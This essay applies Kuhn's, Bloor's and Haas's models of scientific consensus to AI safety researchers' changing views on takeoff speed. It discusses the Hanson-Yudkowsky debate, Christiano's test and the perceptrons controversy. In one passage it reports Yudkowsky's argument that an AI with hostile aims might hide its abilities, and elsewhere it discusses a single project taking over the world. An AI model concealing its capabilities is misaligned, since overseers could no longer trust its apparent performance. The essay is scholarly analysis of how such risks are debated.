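# Telling evidence-driven consensus from fashion: sociology-of-science models applied to AI takeoff views

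## The takeoff question, and what separates evidence from fashion

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. AI safety researchers, who work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, have argued since the 2000s about how fast it would happen. The speed matters for planning because a gradual takeoff would give governments and engineers time to see and correct problems, while a sudden one would force them to rely on whatever they had already prepared. Opinion in the field has shifted at least twice. Between about 2014 and 2021, many researchers moved from expecting a sudden jump to expecting a gradual climb, and by late 2026 many again expected AI to improve itself rapidly.

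Researchers may shift their views in this way because of new evidence or better arguments. They may also follow colleagues they respect, or drift towards whatever view their employers and funders reward. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have built models of how a scientific community changes its mind, and these models imply different patterns that we can observe. An observer can use these patterns to learn how a belief spread, which is a separate question from whether it is true.

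### What "takeoff" covers

The classic definition of takeoff speed is the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) and superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" slippery terms. The word "takeoff" also conflates calendar time, continuity with earlier trends, and one project's lead over the others.

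Calendar time is the simplest of these. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. That seems to match common usage, according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020).

Continuity concerns the shape of the progress curve. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what the earlier trend would predict. The group measures a jump by how many years progress at the old pace would have taken to produce the same gain. Chess programs, for example, jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years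 seem to be rare in technology, and AI Impacts had verified around five. That count excludes measures that rise from zero, as when a factory builds its first scooter.

Whether one project pulls ahead is a question about power. It was central to the dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which was later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. In a live debate in 2011, they argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever smarter machines, would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had.

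A person can hold a fast view on one of these matters and a slow view on another. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 that his core argument did not need a foom of one week and would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson objected that the world might then have a year to destroy a visible AI. Yudkowsky replied that the foom would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years was not unheard-of. Hanson extrapolated from earlier surges in economic growth to a forecast in which, as Yudkowsky described it, the economy ended up doubling every month. That is extremely fast in calendar time, but Hanson expected the gains to spread through a whole economy instead of going to one team.

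Progress can also be fast without being discontinuous. If AI helps design its successors, each step comes a little faster than the last. This feedback loop involves no strict discontinuity, though AI Impacts allowed that it could come to look much like one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the confusion between speed and discontinuity, uses "continuous, but fast" for a single growth curve that becomes very steep. The researcher Tom Davidson has forecast something similar. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought that a small group could take over the world without a step change in anything,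 though this seemed less likely.

### Christiano's test

People used "slow" and "fast" to mean different things, so the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on the order of two measurable events. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.) World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post. That is growth of a little under 3% a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year and a one-year doubling needs 100%, so the test is whether the economy averages at least 19% growth for four years before it grows 100% in one.

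AI Impacts used estimates of gross world product reaching far back into prehistory to check how often growth has met Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff. Output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. The same probably holds for the doubling between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records are sparse. No later period qualifies. A fast takeoff in this sense would therefore be rare by historical standards but not unprecedented.

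A takeoff can pass the test for being slow and still be very disruptive. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour and AI output triples every year. Four years before AI output matches human output, it is only about 1% as large. Over those four years, AI's contribution alone nearly doubles total output, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. In the next year, AI output goes from one to three times human output, and the total doubles again. This counts as a slow takeoff, even though AI output grows from about 1% of human output to most of the economy in five years.

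The test can also err in the other direction. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Yudkowsky's objection that regulators may keep useful AI off the market and that an AI with hostile aims may hide its abilities. Output would then stay flat while capability rose smoothly, and the test would give a result of "fast" for reasons that have little to do with the pace of the technology. The test also doesn't measure whether one project pulls ahead.

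### How opinion moved, 2008 to 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their original debate in blog posts in late 2008. On 10 December, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's claim as a single AI growing in about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He estimated that this would require about sixty doublings of its capability, and thought such growth was far outside what economists or AI researchers would estimate. Yudkowsky disputed that the whole process would take only a week. He allowed that bringing an AI to the critical point could take years of work, but held that it would then improve itself to near the limits of its hardware.

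Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, written for an online reading group, Bostrom concluded that a fast or medium takeoff looked likely and a slow one could not be ruled out.

Two statements of the gradual view appeared in February 2018. On the 23rd, AI Impacts wrote that it had seen no argument that justified thinking a large discontinuity more likely in AI than the very low base rate for all technologies, though it considered the question open. Christiano's essay predicting a slow takeoff came out the next day. Its companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, acknowledged that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed. Christiano later put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

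By 2026 rapid takeoff was again a prominent topic. In February, Cotra described three camps. One expects automated AI research to produce vastly superhuman AI within months, followed by centuries' worth of new technology in months, weeks or even days. A "slow" camp thinks this feedback loop must wait until factories and the rest of the physical supply chain are automated, but still expects an unrecognisable world within years. Sceptics expect no takeoff. In September, *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reported on a white paper whose authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. They warned that AI able to automate its own development might compress a year's advances into weeks, but called such an explosion far from certain.

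The white paper's warning is about calendar time, while the 2018 essays were mainly about continuity. A researcher could have agreed with Christiano then and signed the warning in 2026 without giving up any beliefs, so part of the apparent reversal may be a change of subject.

### Evidence-driven consensus and fashion

Suppose most of a field now holds a view that few of its members held five years ago. The agreement is an *evidence-driven consensus* if it formed because members responded to evidence and arguments, and would probably not have formed without them. It is a *fashion*, or bandwagon, if it spread mainly because others already held the view or because holding it brought rewards. The two differ in whether the agreement would still have formed if the evidence had been different.

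AI Impacts' search for discontinuities had verified around five large jumps. To test whether researchers' move towards gradualism was a fashion, we can ask whether they would still have made it if the search had verified two hundred, with the same authors, readers and funders. If not, the move depended on evidence of this kind. If so, and no other evidence or argument explains it, the move was a fashion. In most real communities, some members would have moved anyway and others would not, so evidence-driven consensus and fashion are two ends of a scale.

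Copying makes the counterfactual harder to apply. If ninety-nine people follow one careful reader, they would have followed that reader to the opposite conclusion too. Their agreement depends on evidence, but only on the reader's share of it. The group would have reached the same conclusion even if the other ninety-nine had each held contrary evidence. The counterfactual therefore has to cover the evidence available to the whole community, and by that standard the group's agreement is much closer to a fashion than its size suggests.

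None of this shows who is right. People who adopt a view to please a funder are still right if the funder is right. Nineteenth-century astronomers had excellent grounds for applying Newton's laws to Mercury, but those laws predict its orbit slightly inaccurately.

Learning from other people can be rational, even when you can't see their evidence. In an example Yudkowsky gave in the 2008 debate, you think there is an 80% probability that a fair coin, already tossed, came up heads (odds of 4:1). You tell someone whose reasoning you trust, and they reply that they think the probability is 25% (odds of 1:3). If they have fully taken your evidence into account and also have independent evidence, their independent evidence must favour tails by 12 to 1, since 4:1 multiplied by 1:12 gives 1:3. You should then adopt the 25% yourself.

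The calculation works only if both conditions hold. If you had both read the same report, its contents would be counted twice. A community of sensible people can therefore drift into a fashion when each person treats an opinion that only repeats earlier ones as new evidence.

### How much a sign is worth

Yudkowsky's 12 to 1 is a *likelihood ratio*. The same quantity measures how much an observed pattern reveals about the origin of a consensus. A *signature* is a pattern that is more likely under one explanation of the consensus than under the other. To get its likelihood ratio, an observer divides the probability of the pattern in an evidence-driven shift by its probability in a fashion, and then applies a simple rule:

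odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that converts cite specific new findings in 60% of evidence-driven shifts and in 40% of fashions, because people who follow a crowd also like to give reasons. Seeing such citations then multiplies the odds that a shift followed evidence by 60/40, or 1.5. An observer who started at even odds moves only to 3:2, a probability of 60%, although the citations sound persuasive on their own. An observer who suspected a fashion and started at 1:4 moves to 3:8, a probability of just 27%. If the converts don't cite specific new findings, the ratio is 40/60, and even odds fall to 2:3.

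The result depends mostly on how often fashions show the pattern. If only 6% of them did, the ratio would be 10 and even odds would become 10:1, although the pattern would be no more common in evidence-driven shifts than before. Anyone who proposes a pattern as a sign of evidence-driven consensus therefore has to find out how often it appears in fashions, which can't be learned from case studies of admirable science.

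Weak signs can add up if they are independent. Three signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 3.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 77%. But a published change of mind, a long essay and a list of cited findings may all come from the same habit of writing things up, in which case they count for little more than one sign.

Widespread agreement is a poor signature because both explanations predict it with near certainty, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and even odds stay even. Eminent supporters raise a similar difficulty, since people like Hinton would be expected both to be won over by strong evidence and to help spread a fashion. Their names on the 2026 warning may well be a reason to take rapid takeoff seriously, but they are weak evidence of how the expectation spread. It would be more informative to compare the date each signatory first came to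 expect rapid takeoff with the dates of new results.

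## Kuhn and the strong programme on why a community changes its mind

Comparing when people changed their minds with when new results appeared is informative only if results can change minds. Scholars have disagreed since the 1960s about how much they do. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that evidence persuades scientists but never compels them. In the 1970s the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor went further and called on sociologists to explain correct and mistaken beliefs by the same kinds of cause. If he was right, it isn't obvious that we can legitimately sort beliefs into evidence-driven and fashionable ones.

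### From paradigm to conversion

Kuhn thought that scientists do most of their research inside a *paradigm*, which supplies them with puzzles and the tools to solve them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains. He used the word so loosely that one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two uses, which Kuhn reduced to two in a 1969 postscript. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including beliefs, values and techniques. In the narrow sense, it is an *exemplar*, a solved problem that researchers use as a model for solving others, often without being able to state the rules they are following.

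A researcher solving puzzles is like a chess player working on a set problem, who treats a failed attempt as a bad move rather than a fault in the rules of chess. Kuhn called puzzles that resist every attempt *anomalies*. If they are worrying enough, the community loses confidence and enters a *crisis*. No fixed number of failures turns a puzzle into a refutation. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier saw evidence against the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance, where Joseph Priestley saw a puzzle the theory had already solved.

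Even in a crisis, scientists don't abandon a paradigm until they have a rival to move to. The people who invent the rival have usually concentrated on the problems that caused the crisis, and they tend to be young or new to the field. Others then convert a few at a time. The pace varies. Few chemists held out against Lavoisier for more than a decade, while Copernicus won few converts for almost a century after his death.

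Kuhn thought that the two sides in such a contest always partly talk past each other, which he called *incommensurability*. They disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many people rejected Newton's dynamics because it gave no cause for the attraction between bodies, and after Newton won, physicists stopped asking for one. The two sides also use the same words differently. The people who called Copernicus mad for moving the earth took a fixed position to be part of what "earth" meant. Kuhn also said that the two sides work in different worlds, though he admitted that he couldn't explain this further. One sees a body falling slowly on a string where the other sees a pendulum. He concluded that nobody can cross from one paradigm to another by neutral steps. Each person switches all at once or not at all, although the community shifts gradually.

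Some scientists never change their minds. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that already knows it. Kuhn defended these holdouts, although people often cite *Planck's principle* to complain about their stubbornness. He argued that they rely on the same confidence that keeps researchers working on a hard puzzle until they solve it or find exactly where the paradigm fails. He also thought that arguments could eventually persuade most scientists. Economists have since tested this claim by measuring what happens to a field after its eminent members die.

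Unexpected predictions are especially persuasive. When Augustin Fresnel proposed a wave theory of light, his opponent Siméon Poisson showed that it had the absurd consequence that a bright spot should appear at the centre of a disc's shadow. The physicist François Arago did the experiment and found the spot, and French resistance collapsed. Kuhn recorded less respectable influences too. Lord Rayleigh once submitted a paper to the British Association with his name accidentally left off. The Association first rejected it as the work of a "paradoxer", then accepted it with profuse apologies when it learned who wrote it. Because only the name had changed, this is unusually clear evidence of deference, though a famous physicist's name is also some evidence that a paper is sound.

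On Kuhn's account, the first supporters of a paradigm that later succeeds are hard to tell apart from the first supporters of a fad. A new paradigm has usually solved only a few problems when it appears, and its established rival often has the better record so far. Those who join early are betting on its promise, and many who make such bets turn out to have been misled. They can't wait for decisive arguments, because someone has to develop the theory before those arguments exist.

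### Shared values and the charge of "mob psychology"

Several philosophers concluded that Kuhn had reduced theory choice to mob psychology. In a later lecture, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, he called this a total misunderstanding and listed five characteristics scientists look for in a theory. It should be accurate, agreeing with experiments and observations in its domain. It should be consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. Its scope should extend beyond the facts it was designed to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated. And it should be fruitful, leading to new discoveries.

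People who share these values can still disagree without making a mistake, as astronomers could when choosing between Ptolemy's system and Copernicus's. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary earth at the centre to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either, but explaining the broad pattern of its motion took one circle in Copernicus's system and two in Ptolemy's.

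In a passage that the philosopher Ernan McMullin quotes, Kuhn allows that reasons may ultimately be decisive for the group, but insists that they "function as values" which people apply differently. Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to the word "values" because people may choose their values as they please but aren't free to decide whether accuracy matters in a theory.

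Samir Okasha raised a more technical difficulty, which *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* examines. He applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule meeting certain reasonable conditions can always combine several rankings into one. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, scope ranks them B, C, A, and simplicity ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three values put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so counting values produces no winner. A community in this position can still reach agreement, but something besides the rankings must settle it, such as a judgement that accuracy matters most, or a respected teacher's preference.

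Kuhn expected scientists in a healthy field to disagree even when they have seen the same evidence, and to change their minds slowly, so neither is a good sign that a field is following fashion.

### Exemplars and anomalies in the takeoff debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson started from different exemplars in 2008. Yudkowsky drew on human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to a species that dominates the planet. Hanson drew on the arrival of farming and industry, when growth sped up greatly and the gains spread well beyond the first innovators. People who reason from human evolution look for a threshold that one project might cross first, while those who reason from economic history look at growth rates and how quickly others catch up.

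For people who expected a sudden jump, an anomaly would be a long series of AI systems from competing firms, each already useful and a little better than the last. For gradualists, it would be a very large jump or a single project far ahead of the rest. Either side could accommodate its anomaly without giving up its view. Yudkowsky allowed in 2008 that years of work might precede the critical point, so a long gradual period is compatible with his position. A gradualist can count a jump among the few large discontinuities that AI Impacts verified in other technologies. These replies may be correct, but they make it hard to agree on when a puzzle has become a refutation.

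The two sides also talked past each other in the way Kuhn described. They used "fast" to mean different things, and they disagreed about standards as well as facts. Yudkowsky, for example, objected to measuring takeoff by world output. But the misunderstanding was only partial, since Hanson and Yudkowsky did clear up their confusion over the one-week takeoff. By 1969 Kuhn was describing such failures as problems of translation between language communities, and this milder description fits the takeoff debate better than his earlier talk of different worlds.

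Kuhn's postscript partly answers the objection that none of this applies to AI safety researchers because they had no shared paradigm to overthrow. He came to hold that the competing schools of an immature field have paradigms of their own. He also allowed for revolutions in communities of perhaps fewer than twenty-five people, so the field was not too small. And he allowed a crisis to come from outside a field, as when biologists had to adapt to the electron microscope, so it doesn't matter that other researchers built the AI systems that prompted the rethinking.

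The sceptic is right about something more important, however. Kuhn thought a mature paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and ensures that a clever practitioner will succeed. But no one can practise on takeoffs, and no one has observed one. Kuhn also pointed out that a community needs to agree only on what its work requires. Chemists in the early nineteenth century all used John Dalton's laws of chemical combination while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Views on takeoff may resemble those views on atoms, since two researchers can run the same experiment on the same language model and expect very different futures.

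The takeoff debate therefore looks more like rivalry between schools than like the overthrow of a paradigm. Kuhn expected such rivalry to end after a notable achievement that draws most people to one side. If researchers converged on gradualism without one, his model doesn't explain why. It also gives us a reason to check whether the converts moved to different problems after changing their minds, which would show that the belief affected their research. Those who carried on exactly as before may have had little at stake in changing their minds and needed little evidence to do so.

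Planck's principle needs adjusting for a young field. Seven years is too short for many opponents to die, but newcomers can have the same effect. Suppose a field has 50 members, 40 of whom expect a fast takeoff, and 150 people then join, 30 of whom expect one. The fast view falls from 80% to 35% although nobody has changed their mind. The newcomers may have had better evidence, or they may have learned the prevailing view from whoever introduced them to the subject. A survey that reports only percentages can't show which of these happened, or whether existing members changed their minds.

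### Bloor's four tenets

Bloor set out the *strong programme* in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). He complained that sociologists had mostly studied the institutions of science and left its content to philosophers. Scholars who did explain beliefs tended to attribute those they considered true to causes inside science, and those they considered false to outside causes such as politics. The course notes *SOCI 325* describe this habit as "non-symmetric".

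He proposed four principles, which the encyclopedia article *Strong programme* lists as causality, impartiality, symmetry and reflexivity. Causality means looking for the conditions that brought a belief about. Impartiality means explaining successful beliefs as well as failures. Symmetry means using the same types of explanation for both. A historian who attributes Lavoisier's success to his careful weighing and Priestley's failure to his stubborn character satisfies impartiality, because both men's beliefs are explained, but violates symmetry, because the types of explanation differ. Reflexivity means that sociologists must accept the same treatment themselves.

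Bloor supplied material for that last exercise in an interview with Briatte (2007). David Edge, a radio astronomer by training, made the appointments to the Edinburgh group, and Bloor thought he had probably filtered candidates so that they shared an outlook. If so, the group's agreement was partly due to hiring, which can produce agreement without anyone persuading or copying anyone else.

The Edinburgh sociologists often explained beliefs by *interests*, arguing that people find a claim credible partly because it serves the aims of their group. Donald MacKenzie used this approach on an early twentieth-century dispute in statistics. Karl Pearson, a eugenicist, wanted to compare the inheritance of traits such as eye colour directly with the inheritance of height, so he favoured a measure of association that made the comparison possible. George Udny Yule did not share that aim and preferred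 a simpler coefficient. Both were competent mathematicians, and MacKenzie's explanation did not require either to have made a mistake. But interests are easy to find afterwards, since almost every belief benefits somebody. To test such an explanation, an observer has to compare people who have similar evidence but different interests, and check whether their beliefs differ as the explanation predicts.

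### The perceptrons controversy

MacKenzie later supervised Mikel Olazaran's doctoral thesis on AI, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). Olazaran developed the thesis's central case in an article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). The dispute was about the *perceptron*, an early neural network that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt led the perceptron project at Cornell. According to *Kernelled Connections* (2020), an essay on the machine's history, his Mark I perceptron had 400 light sensors connected to 512 intermediate units, which were connected to 8 outputs.

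Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford and Charles Rosen's at the Stanford Research Institute also built neural networks. Their opponents were researchers in *symbolic AI*, who wrote programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Marvin Minsky, the leading spokesman for symbolic AI in the dispute, had been at high school with Rosenblatt. The dispute was partly about funding. Minsky told Olazaran that the neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and Seymour Papert, his collaborator, later acknowledged some hostility and a worry that neural network research was absorbing funds.

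In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. The best-known example is "exclusive or", a task in which a machine must respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. A simple perceptron gives each input a weight and responds if the total weight of the inputs that are on exceeds a threshold, *t*. It must not respond when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. It must respond to either input alone, so each weight must exceed *t*. The two weights together then exceed 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so however the machine is trained, it will wrongly respond when both inputs are on if it gets the other cases right.

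A network with an extra layer of adjustable units can do the task, but in 1969 nobody knew a good general method for training one. Minsky and Papert had no proof that the search was hopeless, only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to more layers was sterile, and they allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in a 1970 review that they had mistaken a temporary step for the final structure. He thought the potential of more complex perceptrons was mostly unexplored.

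Few people were left to take up Block's argument. Widrow had moved to engineering problems such as antennas. Rosen's group had lost its neural network funding in 1966 and was building robots within symbolic AI. Rosenblatt carried on without large grants until he died in a boating accident in 1971. An official at his main backer, the Office of Naval Research, recalled budgets there of $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had chosen symbolic AI, could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. Meanwhile, digital computers, which suited symbolic programs, were improving rapidly. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their approach. That absence was partly a result of the competition's collapse, so they were in part citing the consensus as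 evidence for itself.

In the much simpler official history of the dispute, Minsky and Papert proved that neural networks could not work, and researchers gave them up. Olazaran attributes this version to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. This version left out that the proofs covered only simple perceptrons and that the decline began before the book. The arguments had circulated in manuscript, the main projects were already in crisis by about 1965, and the neural network researcher Jack Cowan remembered work slowing by 1962. *Kernelled Connections* notes that some researchers continued throughout the 1970s, mostly outside AI and more often in Europe. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, participants rewrote the history again. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert retold the standard story as a fairy tale about two sisters.

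In his thesis, Olazaran denies that Minsky and Papert's case was intrinsically superior and argues that the closing of the debate made it look superior. His evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Simple perceptrons can't compute exclusive or, and training deeper networks was an unsolved problem at the time. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Olazaran also interviewed many participants in 1989, when the revival of neural networks gave both sides reasons to remember the 1960s differently.

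The counterfactual test separates two conclusions that the official history treated as one. The same community formed both at the same time, while reading the same book. Researchers accepted that simple perceptrons have strict limits because of the evidence, and they would probably not have accepted this if the mathematics had come out differently. Their rejection of neural networks in general went well beyond the proofs, and funding, computers and the departure of the defenders do more to explain it.

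### Does symmetry forbid the question?

Under Bloor's third tenet, symmetry, the same kinds of cause explain true and false beliefs. An observer can still say that reasons produced one consensus and social pressure another, because that distinction doesn't depend on which beliefs are true, and a fashionable belief may be correct. Under symmetry, the observer can't argue that gradualism must have spread through evidence because it is true, but may ask what the gradualists had read and whether it affected them.

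Fuller recalls in *Critical Notice* that philosophers gave Bloor's book a hostile reception. Larry Laudan made one of the best-known attacks in *The Pseudo-Science of Science?* (1981). He was willing to omit truth from explanations of scientists' beliefs, but he thought they had to include rationality. Suppose one chemist accepts a theory after weighing samples and another accepts it because a professor did. Different processes produced the two beliefs, so a good explanation should treat them differently.

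Bloor replied that he had never excluded reasoning. People reason with natural capacities and in ways their communities teach them, so reasoning has causes like anything else. He objected to stopping the explanation at "because it was rational" and looking for causes only when someone goes wrong. In the second edition of his book (1991), he added that social factors are always part of knowledge but never the only part, and that they need not trigger every change. The programme also took observation into account. The science-studies scholar Kuznetsov finds that it borrowed heavily from the philosopher Mary Hesse's empiricism.

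Laudan and Bloor disagreed less about the chemists than their tone suggests. Symmetry is compatible with distinguishing evidence from fashion if "the same kinds of cause" is broad enough to cover both weighing samples and repeating a professor's opinion, but it is hard to believe if the phrase means that the difference between them can't matter.

Harry Collins, another sociologist of science, argued that scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, so evidence alone never ends a dispute. If a community decides what counts as evidence, "responding to evidence" might only mean accepting that community's interpretation. Fresnel's bright spot suggests a partial answer. Poisson could have disputed the demonstration, but that was much harder because he had already worked out what the wave theory implied. People who state in advance what would change their minds leave themselves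 less room for interpretation. Christiano's test could limit that room in the debate over takeoff, at least for people who accept its measure.

Such commitments depend on institutions, including journals that publish failed predictions and employers who tolerate a change of mind. Iseda, in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, argues that any rationality sustained in science should have an institutional basis, which sociologists ought to explain. On this view, evidence-driven consensus also has social causes, namely the arrangements that let evidence influence what a community believes.

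Symmetry survives only as a rule about fairness. Evidence can be one cause of a belief among several, and an observer must look for the others on every side. People who expect a fast takeoff may gain importance and donations from its urgency. Gradualists may find it easier to work at AI companies, and their view makes experiments on today's systems more valuable. Critics of both may gain academic respectability or freedom from regulation. An observer would have to show that any of these possible interests influenced anyone. The same goes for the three explanations that the AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed for the shift towards gradualism.

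An early example from the perceptrons dispute shows the risk of applying the rule to one side only. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would reach average human intelligence in three to eight years, then educate itself "with fantastic speed" and have incalculable powers within months. Minsky denied the quotations. Rosen, whose robot featured in the article, told Olazaran that the article contained a lot of rubbish but had brought his group "a lot of notoriety". Stories about a fast takeoff could attract useful attention long before anyone had a reason to fund research on preventing one.

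### The patterns to look for

The two accounts lead an observer to look in different places.

| What to examine | Kuhn's sequence | Interest explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Events just before the shift | Repeated failures of the old view, and a rival that handles them better | A change in funding, jobs or alliances |
| Who moves first | Newcomers and people working closest to the failures | People with the most to gain |
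| What opponents do | Some convert after a surprising success; others hold out | Some lose resources, leave or fall silent |
| What changes afterwards | The problems people work on and their standards for a solution | Who receives support, and how people tell the history |

A few of these patterns have likelihood ratios far from 1. In an evidence-driven shift, opponents are much more likely than in a fashion to convert against their own interests soon after a prediction they had called absurd comes true. An official history that claims more than the original results established is evidence of fashion, but weaker evidence, because textbooks simplify sound discoveries too. The youth of the first converts is little evidence either way, since young people are also quick to take up fads.

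Both accounts leave out the effect of hearing another person's opinion. Kuhn describes a gradual shift in allegiances, but he gives no way to tell whether a late convert examined the evidence or was swayed by the number of earlier converts. An explanation based on interests can identify who gains from a belief but can miss people who gain nothing and adopt it because their colleagues seem well informed. Neither account predicts how quickly conversions should follow one another. If thirty researchers announce within a month that they now expect a gradual takeoff, Kuhn's followers can look for an anomaly that prompted the change, and Bloor's can look for an interest behind it, but neither approach gives them a way to determine how many of the thirty reached the view independently.

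## Epistemic communities, and when agreement is a sign of knowledge

Thirty researchers who announce the same view within a month may already have read the same books, wanted the same policies and known one another for years. Political scientists have a theory of how such groups come to influence governments. Philosophers have asked when an outsider may treat such a group's agreement as a sign that its members know something.

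### Haas on experts and uncertain governments

An *epistemic community* is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The definition comes from the political scientist Peter Haas's *Introduction* to a 1992 special issue of *International Organization*. He listed four things that members share: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field and therefore which policies would help, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy enterprise, meaning that they direct their professional skills at the same set of problems. Members may come from different disciplines, but Haas thought they were bound by a "shared belief or faith" in particular forms of knowledge or specific truths.

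Such groups gain influence when policymakers are uncertain. Suppose scientists warn a government about damage to the ozone layer, which is invisible. Ministers can't judge from ordinary political experience how serious the damage is or what each response would achieve, so they turn to specialists to interpret the data and may come to delegate responsibility to them. Some of these specialists then gain positions in national administrations and international bodies. Their outlook becomes part of how those institutions work, and it can persist after the balance of power between states has changed.

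Other contributors to the special issue looked for this influence in areas including trade, arms control, whaling and food aid. They compared policymakers' beliefs over time, and compared countries where the experts were active with countries where they weren't. The influence had limits. G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped Britain and the United States plan the postwar economy, and concluded that experts could agree only on matters away from the main political fights.

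Haas was explaining why governments listen to some people rather than others, and his explanation doesn't require those people to be right. A group with mistaken causal beliefs could gain influence in the same way. He warned that people who think their shared understanding serves the common good can still cause serious consequences they didn't foresee. His example was a study of the "cult of the offensive", the faith in attack that took hold among European armies before the First World War. Case studies of influence also don't show how often influential experts are right. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most researchers had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time.

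Members can also disagree about a good deal. Adler (1992) found that the experts behind nuclear arms control were several factions with some common ground against their rivals. AI safety researchers could likewise form an epistemic community without agreeing about takeoff, though they would need to share the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

### The "AI safety epistemic community"

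Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy applied the term to AI in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, April 2024). They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". The groups came together through an interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority).

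The study examines what the community produces at four sites: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. It argues that community-building and knowledge production reinforce each other. Its example is an imagined student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models while reading safety papers on the forums in the evenings. The forums supply readers and authors for the research, and the research gives newcomers something to discuss and work on. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations carry the ideas with them.

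This could well affect beliefs about takeoff. A student who followed that path in 2015 would have come across Bostrom's conclusion that a fast or medium takeoff was likely, but Christiano didn't publish his essay until three years later. But the method can't show that any particular belief spread in this way. Most growing fields, including those whose conclusions nobody doubts, recruit students, train them and publish research, so finding these activities has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to explore the neighbouring AI ethics community in depth, which left them without a comparison group. The forums also existed both when many researchers expected a sudden jump and when many later moved towards gradualism, so they may explain how a view spread once some people held it, but not why the favoured view changed.

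Dated texts are more useful for that purpose. *From Paperclips to Bombs* analyzes 884 posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. It identifies two coexisting ways of framing AI risk. The same approach could show when arguments for gradualism appeared and who adopted them, though a post's framing is only a rough guide to its author's beliefs.

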